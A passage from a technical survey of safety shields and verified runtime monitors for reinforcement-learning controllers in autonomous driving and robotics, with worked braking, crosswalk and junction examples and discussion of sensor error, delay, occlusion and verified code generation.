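Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents, which is the share of unsafe scenarios that the edited policy repaired. The edited policy also made 13 safe scenarios unsafe, so the number of unsafe scenarios fell by 43%. The retrained policy repaired almost as many but made 593 safe scenarios unsafe. Its training data contained only scenarios where the original policy had failed, which may explain why it lost so much of its earlier skill.

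The gate's mistakes account for some of the remaining incidents. It never opened in 42 of the 244 unsafe scenarios, so the car drove as before. In another 85, it opened but didn't prevent the incident. It also opened in 85 scenarios that the original policy had handled safely, including the 13 that became unsafe.

In one scenario that Guan and Li examine closely, the car approaches a red light while another vehicle enters its path from the side. The original policy slows down for the light and collides with the other vehicle. The edited policy intervenes three times, for a total of 2.1 seconds, and speeds up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s. The car clears the other vehicle by 53 cm. When the researchers removed either of the first two interventions, the vehicles collided.

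This counts as a repair because the car avoided a collision and stayed on the road. But the other vehicle followed its recorded path and could not react, and the definition of an incident doesn't include traffic lights. A safety layer that avoids every position the other vehicle could reach would probably not have allowed the car to pass so closely.

A learner can also account for recoverability from the start of training. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) does this for a four-legged robot. Before each movement, a filter predicts what would happen if the robot stopped from its present motion. It checks the distance to obstacles along 120 laser beams at 20 future moments, and changes the movement if the robot could not stop safely. The training accounts for how the filter changes the movements the learner proposes.

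In the most altered simulated surroundings, the robot reached its goal in 61.4% of attempts. When Cinun and Hu instead trained the learner as though the filter never changed its proposals, the rate was 6.2%. On two real-world courses, the robot succeeded in 73.3% and 76.7% of attempts. These success rates may not carry over to driving, because a walking robot can usually stop within a short distance, while a car at motorway speed needs far more room.

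## Guarantees that cover several possible environments

A model monitor detects a departure from the model only after it has happened, when it may be too late for the car to stop. If developers can foresee the departure, such as a wet or icy road, they can include it in the proof from the start. The guarantee then covers a set of possible environments, assuming the real one is among them.

### Three possible roads

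Fulton and Platzer do this with a list of models in their 2019 paper. Each model in the list has its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. Their method, *model update learning*, repeats three steps at every decision:

1. Discard every model whose monitor rejects the last observed movement.
2. Permit only the actions that are safe in all the remaining models.
3. Let the learner choose one of these actions, carry it out and learn from the result.

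Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s is 115 m behind a stationary queue. Every half second, it chooses to accelerate at 2 m/s², hold its speed or brake fully. Its list of possible environments contains a dry, a wet and an icy road, which differ only in how hard the car can brake.

| Road | Full braking | Distance needed to accelerate | Distance needed to hold speed | Speed after braking for 0.5 s |
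|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8 m/s² | 37.8 m | 35.0 m | 16.0 m/s |
| Wet | 5 m/s² | 54.4 m | 50.0 m | 17.5 m/s |
| Icy | 2 m/s² | 120.5 m | 110.0 m | 19.0 m/s |

The needed distances include the half second until the next decision and the stop after it. At 115 m from the queue, accelerating would be safe on a dry or wet road but not on ice, so the car may only hold its speed or brake. If it brakes for half a second and then measures 17.5 m/s, it discards the dry and icy models. It may then hold 17.5 m/s until it is 39.4 m from the queue, whereas it would have to start braking at 85.3 m if the icy model were still possible.

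Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the car visits satisfies the safety limit, provided that one model in the list is accurate. The car does not need to identify which one. The accurate model always stays in the list because its monitor never rejects a real movement. Every action the car takes is therefore safe in that model, and the model's proof shows that such actions keep the car within the safety limit.

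The theorem has two further conditions. First, the car must start in the accurate model's safe set. Since nobody knows which model is accurate, the car should start in the safe sets of all of them, which at 20 m/s means at least 100 m from the queue. Second, there must always be an action that all the remaining models permit. Full braking meets this condition here, but the condition would fail if one model permitted only braking and another permitted only swerving.

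### Braking to find out

If the car in the example holds its speed, it learns nothing about the road, because all three models predict 20 m/s. Full braking is a *distinguishing action*, since the models predict different results for it. In a second version of the algorithm, the learner sometimes deliberately chooses such an action, as long as it is safe in every remaining model. Fulton and Platzer prove that this algorithm will eventually eliminate a wrong model if every state offers a safe action that distinguishes it from the accurate one.

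The choice of experiment determines which models the learner can tell apart. Braking at 4 m/s² would separate ice from the other two roads, but not wet from dry, because the car can brake that hard on both. In a small example from the paper, a poor first experiment makes later ones useless. The learner may set a number $x$ once, to 0 or 1, and $x$ then grows at a rate of 0, 5 or $x$. Setting it to 1 would separate all three models. Setting it to 0 shows only whether the rate is 5. If it isn't, $x$ stays at 0 under both remaining models, and the learner can never tell them apart.

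Experiments on a public road also carry risks that the models may leave out. None of the three models in the example includes a following vehicle, whose driver may not expect a sudden brake test.

### Changing a model and its proof together

Writing and proving every model by hand would be slow. Fulton and Platzer instead use *verification-preserving model updates*, each of which takes a model with its proof and returns a changed model with a changed proof. An update can change the proof because developers can write KeYmaera X proofs as short programs, which other software can edit. For a car approaching an obstacle, the program specifies the loop invariant, that the distance to the obstacle is greater than $v^2/(2B)$, and leaves most of the rest of the proof to automatic search. To produce the wet-road version, an update replaces the braking rate $B$ with 5 in both the model and the proof.

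Other updates change more than a number. One adds an unknown disturbance to the equations of motion and tightens the guards to account for it. Another replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle, so the controller must keep clear of the whole circle. A third starts without a model, searches for linear equations that fit recorded data, and derives a controller and a proof from them.

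In all these updates, a model's equations are assumptions about the world, so they can be based on data. Its guards must follow from the equations and the safety limit, so the software derives them. KeYmaera X can check the new proof, but it can't check whether equations that fit past data will fit future driving conditions. Fulton and Platzer recommend making most updates before the vehicle runs, because new models and proofs take time to compute.

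### Cruise control, a junction and a crosswalk

The main experiment uses the cruise control problem from their 2018 paper, with an unknown factor $p$ that multiplies the relative acceleration. If $p=0.5$, braking at a nominal 5 m/s² reduces the closing speed by only 2.5 m/s each second. The simulator drew a new $p$ for each of 1,000 training episodes and kept it constant during the episode, which lasted at most 100 steps.

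Model update learning had no crashes. Justified Speculative Control, the older method, crashed 204 times, or about once in every five episodes, and collected much less reward.

The experiment was designed to satisfy the theorem's main premise, since the true value of $p$ was always among the candidates and never changed during an episode. The absence of crashes therefore mainly confirms that the program works as the theorem predicts, which was worth checking because Fulton and Platzer had translated the monitors into Python by hand. The higher reward is more informative because no theorem guarantees it. It shows that acting safely in several models at once did not make this follower too cautious to be useful.

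In the second case, a car crosses a junction where there is another car and then meets a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The pedestrian may keep walking along the pavement or step onto the crosswalk at any point along its width. The junction and the crosswalk are separate subtasks, and the car restores the full list of models when it moves from the first to the second. This is safe only if every state in which the first subtask can end is a safe starting state for the second.

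Fulton and Platzer present this case as a demonstration and give no crash counts. In the braking example, the car can test its brakes, but it has no comparable test for a pedestrian's intentions, so it has to allow for both possibilities until the pedestrian has either stepped out or walked past.

### Bounds instead of a list

A list of three braking strengths omits the values between them. If wet leaves limit braking to 3.5 m/s², the car slows from 20 to 18.25 m/s in half a second. None of the three models predicts this, so the car discards them all. Fulton and Platzer's algorithm, as written, then permits every action, because it allows any action that is safe in all the remaining models, and none remain. Yet the icy model's guards would have protected the car, since a car that can brake at 3.5 m/s² needs less room to stop than one limited to 2 m/s².

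Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, avoid such gaps by proving a single model safe for all values of an unknown quantity within stated bounds. The guards contain the bounds instead of the unknown value. For the car, the guards would use the lowest braking rate still possible, at first 2 m/s². When measurements show that the car can brake harder than that, it raises the bound and the guards become less strict, without a new proof. The original proof must show that a tighter bound never turns a safe state into an unsafe one.

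Measurements contain noise, so each new bound may be wrong. The developer therefore sets a *safety budget*, the total probability of error allowed, such as one in a million. Each new bound uses up part of it. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $n$ independent readings with average $\bar m$ give the lower bound

$$b_{\text{low}}=\bar m-z_\varepsilon\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

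where $z_\varepsilon$ depends on the accepted probability of error $\varepsilon$ and is about 4.75 for one in a million. With $\sigma=0.5$ m/s², a single reading of 5 m/s² gives a bound of only 2.6 m/s². If the car instead uses 25 readings that average 5 m/s², the bound is 4.5 m/s². The stopping distance from 20 m/s, which the car has to assume, falls from 100 m without any reading to 76 m with one and 44 m with 25.

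The learner may choose when to use the budget, but it must choose before it has access to the readings. Otherwise it could take many readings and keep only the most favourable. For a similar reason, it can't reuse a reading for a later decision.

Feng and colleagues prove that a whole run stays safe with probability at least one minus the budget, provided the environment is what they call *compatible*, meaning that the equations, stated bounds and noise description are all correct. Once the learner has used up the budget, it must keep its last bounds, but the guarantee still holds.

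Their main examples involve trains. In one, the brakes respond to commands in an unknown way. In another, the slope of the track is unknown and changes with position, so a measurement becomes less informative as the train moves away from where it was taken. If the effect of the slope can change by at most $k$ per metre, the bound has to loosen by $k$ for every metre travelled.

Sometimes the safety limit itself is uncertain. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) prepares a shield in advance for a set of possible limits and adapts it as a robot discovers new obstacles, because computing one from scratch at that point could take dangerously long.

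### Probabilities known only as ranges

Some uncertainties concern how often something happens, such as how often pedestrians walk fast. In a *robust MDP*, the developer states only a range for each probability, such as 20% to 50%. The lowest risk that the car can guarantee from a state $s$ is then

$$R(s)=\min_a\;\max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}P(s')\,R(s').$$

The car picks the action $a$, and an imagined opponent picks the worst probabilities $P$ from the allowed set $\mathcal P(s,a)$. Collision states have a risk of 1.

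The opponent can't choose the top of every range at once, because the probabilities have to sum to 1. Suppose the car edges towards a crosswalk where a pedestrian may wait, walk or run:

| Pedestrian | Range | Later collision risk | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 50–80% | 0 | 50% | 80% |
| Walks | 10–40% | 1% | 30% | 15% |
| Runs | 5–20% | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Total risk | | | 2.3% | 0.65% |

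If the limit is 1%, the shield's decision depends on which case it uses. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Brorholt and colleagues, gives a simpler example, in which an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield, which they call *robust*, uses 30% and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses 10% and allows it.

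With more data, the two shields can reach the same decision. If 60 of 400 trials end in the unsafe state, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 19%, and both shields allow the action. If 100 do, the interval is about 21% to 30%, and both block it.

### Learning the ranges from samples

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build a robust shield for an MDP whose probabilities are unknown. They sample each action many times in each state and calculate a confidence interval for every transition probability. They then apply their violation budget to the resulting robust MDP, where the expected budget must not grow even under the worst probabilities in those intervals.

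If the true probabilities lie in the ranges, every policy the shield permits stays within the risk limit. Under some further assumptions, the best permitted policy also earns almost as much reward as the best policy that is safe for all the probabilities in the ranges. With more samples, the ranges shrink and the shield blocks less.

In their experiments, all the ranges contained the true probabilities with 95% confidence. The 5% chance that at least one range is wrong matters if the risk limit is strict. With a limit of 1%, the proof allows a total violation probability of up to $0.05+0.95\times0.01\approx6\%$, so a developer who wants a low overall risk also needs a much higher confidence level.

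The sampling requires a simulator in which the program can try every action in every state. Sampling also can't show that an outcome is impossible, so the developer must either know which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition.

The second assumption requires many samples when rare events matter. Suppose a model has 1,000 states and four actions, and an action has had the same outcome in every trial. By Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' formula, ruling out any other outcome takes about 19,000 samples if the minimum probability is 1 in 1,000, and about 19 million if it is 1 in a million. The program has to repeat this sampling for each of the 4,000 combinations of state and action.

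The tests covered media streaming, a grid world and Pac-Man, but not driving. Each problem had two versions and was tested with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever the program could build them. A shield that used only the most likely probabilities instead of ranges often missed that level with small or moderate samples, although it frequently earned a high reward.

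The robust shields' safety came with lower rewards when data were scarce. In one version of Pac-Man, the ranges were at first so wide that no shield could satisfy the limit. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a violation could occur with a true violation rate of 6%, so the evidence for strict limits comes from the proof.

### Learning the ranges while acting

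A car on the road can't try every action in every state beforehand. Brorholt and colleagues let the learner collect the data while it acts. They assume that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. The program counts how often each transition occurs, and after every 1,000 episodes it recalculates the probability ranges and builds a new shield.

A cautious shield can prevent the learner from collecting the data that would make the shield less cautious. If an action's estimated risk ranges from 10% to 30% and the shield blocks it, the learner never tries the action and the range never shrinks, even if the true risk is 12%. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the learner ignore the shield in 5% of its decisions and pick any action at random. When they restricted these random choices to actions the shield permits, the learner missed better routes in two of the five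 test problems.

This exception would be hard to accept on a road, because a car that decides ten times a second would make a random, unshielded choice every two seconds on average.

The five test problems have between 202 and 2,000 states. In "crossroads", which has no traffic, the learner chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The table shows the final policies for these two problems.

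| Problem | Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads | None | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Crossroads | Adaptive | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Gravity | Adaptive | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Gravity | Built from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

In the gravity problem, the adaptive shield was about as safe as the one built from the true probabilities, but the learner using it earned less than half the reward. The update frequency also made a large difference. When the shield was updated every 250 episodes, no episodes were unsafe, but the reward fell to −2.32. When it was updated every 2,000 episodes, the reward rose to 12.92, but 8.2% of episodes were unsafe.

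The cautious shield missed its safety target in a third problem, where an aircraft has to avoid another one. It was meant to keep the risk below 5%, but the final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The learner had found a mediocre route early, and the shield kept it on that route because there was little data on the alternatives, some of which may have been safer. An optimistic shield let the learner explore more of them.

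*RECREG* gives each step its own risk allowance and has three modes, with guarantees that weaken as less is known about the environment. When the exact probabilities are known, the method stays within the risk limit from the start of training. When they are estimated from data, the guarantee is statistical. Without a model, the method learns the risk of each action directly. These estimates provably become correct in the long run, but that does not protect the learner early in training.

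### Inferring friction from recent movement

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, estimate the effect of hidden quantities such as friction and mass while a robot moves. They predict the next state as a weighted sum,

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t),$$

where the functions $g_i$ are neural networks trained beforehand. Only the weights $b_i$ depend on the present conditions, and the program can quickly recalculate them from recent movements without retraining anything.

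For each of several actions that the learner might choose, the shield predicts the result and subtracts a margin for prediction errors. It picks at random from the safest of the actions that still pass. If none passes, it takes the one with the best score. The margin comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses the size of past errors to choose a margin that should cover the next error with a given probability, here 98%.

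The theorem guarantees that, on average, at most 2% of steps violate the safety limit, provided a safe action always exists and the margin works as intended. For a car that decides ten times a second, that allows an average of one violation every five seconds. The result is therefore much weaker than a proof that no violation occurs, or that a whole trip stays within a risk limit.

The experiments used two simulated robots that had to reach goals, press buttons, push objects and drive in circles. One robot is called "Car", but the tasks involved no road traffic. During training, friction, mass, gravity and two other quantities varied between 0.3 and 1.7. The tests used values outside this range, between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and more obstacles.

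A learner with the shield and a safety term in its training achieved a better balance of reward and violations than six established methods, even though those methods received the true values of the hidden quantities. With the wheeled robot, the two additions made episodes take 18% to 39% longer to compute. Kwon and colleagues warn of false confidence if the data used to train the functions $g_i$ cover extreme conditions poorly.

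### Events outside the set

The car in the first example has models of three roads. Suppose it is instead on wet ice, where it can brake at only 1 m/s² and needs 200 m to stop from 20 m/s. The method treats a distance of 115 m from the queue as safe, since even the icy model needs only 100 m. If the car brakes fully at once from 115 m, it still hits the queue at 13 m/s. After half a second it measures its speed as 19.5 m/s and discards all three models, but it was outside the real safe set from the beginning. Feng and colleagues' method would fail in the same way if the developer had set the lowest possible braking rate at 2 m/s².

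A robust MDP has the same limitation. It allows for the worst-case probabilities, but only for transitions that the model contains. If the model has no cyclist riding against the traffic, that cyclist has a probability of zero in every case the shield covers. Sampling doesn't help if the simulator also omits such cyclists. If the simulator includes them but their probability is below the assumed minimum, the program may wrongly rule them out.

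Widening the set covers more of these cases but makes the car drive more cautiously in normal traffic. Adding wet ice would require the car to start at least 200 m from the queue at 20 m/s and to drive as if the road were wet ice until it had tested its brakes.

### Conditions that change after the data were gathered

Statistical ranges allow for the small size of a sample, but not for changes in the conditions under which it was collected. Suppose researchers observe 1,000 pedestrians on dry days, and a third of them walk fast. The 95% interval is about 30% to 36%. Suppose also that half of pedestrians walk fast in heavy rain, well outside that interval. If an action leads to a collision with probability 0.00025 when the pedestrian walks fast, and never otherwise, its worst-case risk over the interval is about 0.00009. The action therefore meets a limit of 0.0001, but its real risk in heavy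 rain is 0.000125, which exceeds the limit.

Collecting more data on dry days makes the problem worse. With 100,000 pedestrians, the interval shrinks to between 33.0% and 33.6%, so even a slight change in behavior puts the true value outside it.

An adaptive shield that keeps counting has a similar problem. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the probabilities never change. After 10,000 observations on dry days and 1,000 in the rain, the combined estimate would be about 35%, although the true figure in the rain is 50%. A developer could keep separate counts for rain, discard old data or widen the ranges, but the confidence level would then depend partly on someone's judgement about which data still apply.

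Model update learning can also fail when conditions change, because the theorem requires the same model to stay accurate for the whole trip. Suppose the car has discarded the icy model and is driving at 17.5 m/s, 45 m from the queue, which the wet model allows. If the rest of the road is icy, the car hits the queue at 11.2 m/s despite full braking. Feng and colleagues' position-dependent bounds could cover grip that changes gradually. But grip changes abruptly at the edge of an icy patch, so $k$ would have to be so large that a measurement would be almost useless a few metres further on.

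The car could restore the full list from time to time, as Fulton and Platzer's does between the junction and the crosswalk. The guarantee then holds only if the car is still in the safe set of every model it restores. At 17.5 m/s, the icy model requires 77 m, so at 45 m it is too late to restore that model. To be able to restore it at any time, the car has to keep enough distance for ice throughout the trip, so it gains little by discarding the icy model.

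## Sensing, delay, software and trials on real vehicles

A correct model protects the car only if the controller gets the true state in time and the software behaves as assumed in the proof. Sensors are inexact, computation takes time, and parked vans can block the view.

### What errors and delays cost

For the follower at 30 m/s behind a leader at 25 m/s, both able to brake at 11.5 m/s², the safe distance was 21.6 m with a reaction time of 0.32 s. If the sensors and computer add another 0.2 s before the brakes respond, the follower travels 6 m farther before it starts to slow. If it still keeps a distance of 21.6 m and the leader brakes fully, the cars collide after 2.1 s at a closing speed of 11 m/s.

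Measurement errors use up the distance too:

| Error | Distance lost |
|---|---|
| Gap measured 2 m too long | 2.0 m |
| Follower's own speed measured 1 m/s too low | 2.9 m |
| Leader's speed measured 2 m/s too high | 4.5 m |
| Extra delay of 0.2 s | 6.0 m |

The follower needs about 37 m to allow for all four at once. Even the smallest matters, because a follower that is 2 m too close hits the stopped leader at 6.8 m/s.

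A delay also means that the shield works with an old state. In the crosswalk example, the car was doing 8 m/s with 10 m to go, and the shield permitted braking at 2 m/s². If that observation is 0.2 s old and the car has held its speed, only 8.4 m remain, and only immediate full braking is still safe. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² for the next half second, it will reach the crosswalk at 3.4 m/s despite full braking afterwards.

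A shield can correct for a known delay. It calculates where the car is now from the old observation and the commands it has sent since. It can't do this for other road users, so it has to consider every place they could have reached. For example, a pedestrian who walks at up to 2 m/s may have moved up to 0.4 m in 0.2 s. The shield then permits only actions that are safe in all these possible states.

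If the delay varies and the observations carry no time stamp, the shield has to allow for the longest delay. With a delay of up to 0.3 s, the car might be only 7.6 m from the crosswalk, which is too close to stop even with full braking. The developer therefore has to include the delay in the safe set from the start, so that the car brakes earlier.

### A model monitor with noisy sensors

The model monitor compares each observed movement with the equations. If the equations predict a closing speed of 2.5 m/s and the radar measures 2.53 m/s, an exact check fails, although nothing unusual has happened. With real sensors, it would fail at almost every step. In Justified Speculative Control, each false alarm would lift the learner's restrictions.

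Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, derive monitors that tolerate readings up to a stated distance $\Delta$ from the true value. The monitor accepts two consecutive readings if the model allows some true value within $\Delta$ of the first to lead to a true value within $\Delta$ of the second.

The controller needs a matching margin. Its actions must keep the car in the safe set for every true value within $\Delta$ of the reading, and this must still hold at the next reading. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the car stays in the safe set if the controller meets this condition, the sensor error stays within $\Delta$, and every check passes.

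They treat imperfect brakes and steering in a similar way. If a car travelling at 8 m/s is commanded to brake at 4 m/s² for half a second, and its real deceleration may differ from the command by up to 0.5 m/s², the monitor accepts any new speed between 5.75 and 6.25 m/s.

The monitor's tolerance for measurement error can hide a slow change. Suppose the model assumes a leader at constant speed, the radar is accurate to 0.1 m/s, and the monitor checks every half second. Two readings of the same speed can then differ by 0.2 m/s. A leader braking gently at 0.4 m/s² loses 0.2 m/s between checks, so the monitor may accept every step, even though the leader is 2 m/s slower after ten steps. Mitsch and Platzer show that if measurement error is at most $\Delta$, the true value can drift by up to $2\Delta(n+1)$ from the model's prediction over $n$ accepted steps. A controller that relies on such a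 monitor needs a margin for all of that drift.

Their second monitor tracks the range of true values consistent with all the readings so far. If the first reading of the leader's speed is 20.0 m/s, the constant speed must be between 19.9 and 20.1 m/s. A second reading of 19.8 m/s allows only 19.7 to 19.9 m/s, so only 19.9 m/s fits both. A third reading of 19.6 m/s rules out that speed too, and the monitor raises the alarm after one second. One faulty reading can also trigger the alarm, so the method depends on other software to remove outliers first.

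Mitsch and Platzer tested several monitors in simulation. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With noisy sensors, the train monitor accepted 98% of the steps that fitted the model, and the water tank monitor accepted 93%. At the train monitor's rate, a car that checks ten times a second would have a false alarm every five seconds on average. They also derived a monitor for motorway traffic in less than two minutes, but did not simulate it.

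### Learning from images

So far the shield has received positions and speeds as numbers, but many learned drivers work from camera images. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate vision network to find the objects that matter for safety and pass their positions to a controller monitor derived from a proof. The learner receives the whole image, so it can also respond to things the vision network does not detect, such as items that earn a reward.

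The vision network needs little labelled data in these simple scenes. Hunt and colleagues took one picture of each object and one background, pasted the objects onto the background in many positions and orientations, and trained the network on the resulting images.

The monitor uses the same kind of guard as the train in *CESAR*, but first subtracts a margin $\varepsilon$ from the measured distance to allow for errors. At 8 m/s, with full braking of 4 m/s² and half a second until the next decision, the vehicle needs a measured distance of 12 m to hold its speed without a margin, and 13 m with a margin of 1 m.

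If the learner proposes a forbidden action, the program replaces it with a permitted one picked at random. Hunt and colleagues prove that the best policy under this rule gets as much reward as the best safe policy without it. The learner gains nothing by proposing a forbidden action, because the result is the same as picking a permitted action at random.

One study compared its method with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, in four simple simulations. In the "cleaning" task, the learner can earn more reward by breaking the rules, because hitting an obstacle scatters new items that it is rewarded for collecting.

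| Task | Unsafe actions in training: PPO | Unsafe actions: with monitor | Final reward: PPO | Final reward: with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting objects on a grid | 14,108 | 0 | 10 | 14.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Cleaning | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The monitor removed all unsafe actions and reduced reward little or not at all. But the scenes were flat and uncluttered, and in the tasks with continuous motion, separate sensors supplied the learner's own speed and direction.

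The safety result depends on the vision network placing every relevant object within $\varepsilon$ of its true position. Hunt and colleagues described their assumptions about the vision system as weak in the 2020 preprint of the same title, but in the 2021 version they call this one "strong" because nobody can yet verify such a bound for an object detector. They also call it strong because there is no convincing evidence that bounded errors cover all the ways detectors fail. No safety margin helps if the network misses a pedestrian altogether, as one network missed an obstacle in the Fail2Drive tests.

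The theorem also assumes, less obviously, that the *measured* positions move as the equations describe. Even small errors can violate this assumption if they change from one image to the next. Suppose the car is travelling at 8 m/s, 12.5 m from an obstacle, and measures the distance as 13.1 m. The monitor permits it to hold its speed, and half a second later it is 8.5 m away. If the next measurement is 7.5 m, still within the 1 m error bound, subtracting the margin leaves 6.5 m. Full braking takes 8 m, so no action passes the monitor. Full braking would in fact be safe, but the car does it only if the developer has made it the fallback for when no action is permitted.

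The type of detector that Hunt and colleagues used processes 52 to 142 images per second. A car at 30 m/s travels 0.2 to 0.6 m while it waits for one result, so detection speed was not the main obstacle.

### Road users out of sight

Even a perfect detector can't detect a car hidden behind a parked van. Kamran (2024), in *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving under Uncertainty*, adds an imaginary vehicle to each crossing lane, at the nearest point hidden from the sensors, and assumes it approaches at the speed limit. For visible vehicles, the safety layer assumes the worst distance and speed within three standard deviations of the measurement. It also assumes that vehicles in crossing lanes accelerate up to the speed limit and that the vehicle ahead brakes.

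The layer simulates the proposed action until the next decision, 0.3 s later, under all these assumptions. It permits the action if the car could still stop before the crossing lane or clear that lane before another vehicle arrives. Otherwise, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre. The calculation is short because it covers only one decision step and only the closest vehicle in each lane. Kamran contrasts this with an earlier method by Isele and colleagues, which predicts the motion of every nearby vehicle over a longer period.

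Suppose the car is waiting at a junction and needs to travel 8 m to clear the crossing lane. Accelerating at 3 m/s², it needs 2.3 s, and Kamran's layer requires a further margin of 0.5 s. With a clear view of 40 m and a speed limit of 50 km/h, a hidden car needs at least 2.9 s to arrive, so the waiting car may go. If a parked van cuts the view to 30 m, a hidden car could arrive in 2.2 s. The waiting car then has to stay, or edge forward for a better view as long as it can still stop before the crossing lane. These calculations assume that hidden drivers obey the speed limit. At 72 km/h, a car 40 m away arrives in 2 s, before the waiting car has cleared the lane.

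Permitted actions still differ in how likely they are to lead to an emergency stop later. Kamran's learner therefore estimates the whole range of possible returns for each action, not only the average. It compares actions by the average of their worst outcomes, and a setting between 0 and 1 determines what fraction of outcomes to include. At 0.1, for instance, it averages the worst 10%. The developer can change the setting after training.

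Kamran compared this driver with ordinary Q-learning and with a simple rule that always takes the fastest permitted action, all using the same safety layer. The intervention score measures how abruptly the layer had to correct the car. These results are for a sensor whose distance error has a standard deviation of 2 m, twice that in training.

| Driver | Average time to cross | Intervention score |
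|---|---|---|
| Fastest permitted action | 7.8 s | 92.3 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 21.4 s | 14.2 |
| Risk-aware learner, fastest setting | 8.8 s | 43.0 |
| Risk-aware learner, most comfortable setting | 11.1 s | 25.5 |

None of the drivers collided in training or in the 30 test scenarios. The risk-aware learner crossed in no more than about half the time ordinary Q-learning took, and it needed far less correction than the simple rule did.

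The simulation made the safety layer's task easier because it never produced an error larger than three standard deviations, the limit the layer assumes. If real errors are normally distributed, about one reading in 370 falls outside that limit. With a reading every 0.3 s, that happens roughly every two minutes for each measured quantity. Most of these errors would be harmless, but the guarantee wouldn't cover them.

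### Unknown intentions

No sensor measures whether another driver means to yield, so Kamran's junction learner infers it from the last five observations. In one example, the other car slows down, and the learner's estimated value of accelerating into the junction rises. When the other driver keeps going, accelerating has a larger chance of a bad outcome, so the learner doesn't do it. The safety layer doesn't rely on this inference, so a wrong guess can make the drive slower or less comfortable but not less safe.

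For motorway merging, Kamran treats each of the other drivers' intentions as a hidden quantity, and uses one network to predict it and another to choose the manoeuvre. In tests on recorded traffic, the learning driver succeeded in every merge when it also had the safety layer, and it coped with false predictions of intention.

*Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning* trains a second policy in case the first guess about other drivers is wrong. The first policy learns to cross a junction as fast as possible. The second learns the same task but receives a penalty for driving at speeds similar to the first's, so it drives differently, in this case more slowly. Half of its training runs begin in states the first policy reached, because it may have to take over mid-manoeuvre.

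A planner then chooses between the two policies. It simulates each one against several combinations of aggressive and cooperative drivers, drops the combinations that don't match the observed speeds, and selects the policy with the fewest simulated collisions.

When other drivers behaved differently than in training, the first policy alone succeeded in 49.6% of runs and the second alone in 95.4%. Without practice in taking over, the second policy succeeded in 88.5%. The second policy is a large improvement on the first, but it still failed in almost one run in twenty, and the method has no proof behind it. The planner chooses the less risky policy, which may still be too risky, so a shield would also need to check the chosen action.

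### Cutting motion into steps

The proofs in differential dynamic logic cover every moment between two decisions. Many other shields use a model that divides the road into cells and time into steps. If each step lasts half a second, a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m per step, so it can be in front of a 3 m wide crosswalk at one step and beyond it at the next. A shield that checks only the positions at each step misses a collision in between. Mitsch and Platzer raise this objection to shields based on discrete models, which on their own guarantee nothing about the continuous motion. The developer has to show separately that the discrete model covers everything that happens between steps.

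Cells also make it harder to limit speed and acceleration. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, calculate these from differences between positions. With positions $s_t$ and time steps of length $\tau$, the speed and acceleration are

$$\frac{s_t-s_{t-1}}{\tau}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{s_t-2s_{t-1}+s_{t-2}}{\tau^2}.$$

Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, needs four positions. A limit on jerk matters because sudden changes in force can injure passengers.

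Cano and colleagues prove that the state needs to store only three of the four positions, because the shield considers the fourth when it checks where an action might lead. They also prove that, in general, no smaller number works. On a road with 200 cells, storing three positions instead of four reduces the possible histories from 1.6 billion to 8 million. They reduce the work further by applying the limits on speed, acceleration and jerk in that order, so the program can skip any history that breaks an earlier limit.

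The size of the cells determines how precise these limits can be. With 0.5 m cells and 0.5 s steps, an error of one cell in the latest position changes the calculated acceleration by 2 m/s². With 0.1 s steps, the same error changes it by 50 m/s², which makes the limit useless. A shield that reacts faster therefore needs much smaller cells as well as shorter steps, which further increases the number of histories.

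### From the proof to the machine code

The formulas in a safety proof must be translated into a program before a car can run them. In their 2019 experiments, Fulton and Platzer divided the continuous motion into conservative time steps and rewrote the monitors by hand in Python, working from C code that ModelPlex had generated. A mistyped sign in one of the guards would have left the car unprotected even though the proof was still valid.

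Rounding can cause the same problem. The proof uses exact real numbers, but a computer stores a limited number of digits. A controller that rounds distances to the nearest 0.1 m turns 11.96 m into 12.0 m, and then permits an action that needs 12 m. Rounding measured distances down and required distances up would be safe, but someone has to ensure that the program does this everywhere.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) automates the whole translation. It takes a proved model and produces an executable program, with a proof that the safety result still holds for that program. According to its abstract, this covers the step from real numbers to machine arithmetic and the step from a model that leaves choices open to machine code. The remaining assumption, which the program checks while it runs, is that the physical surroundings behave as the model describes.

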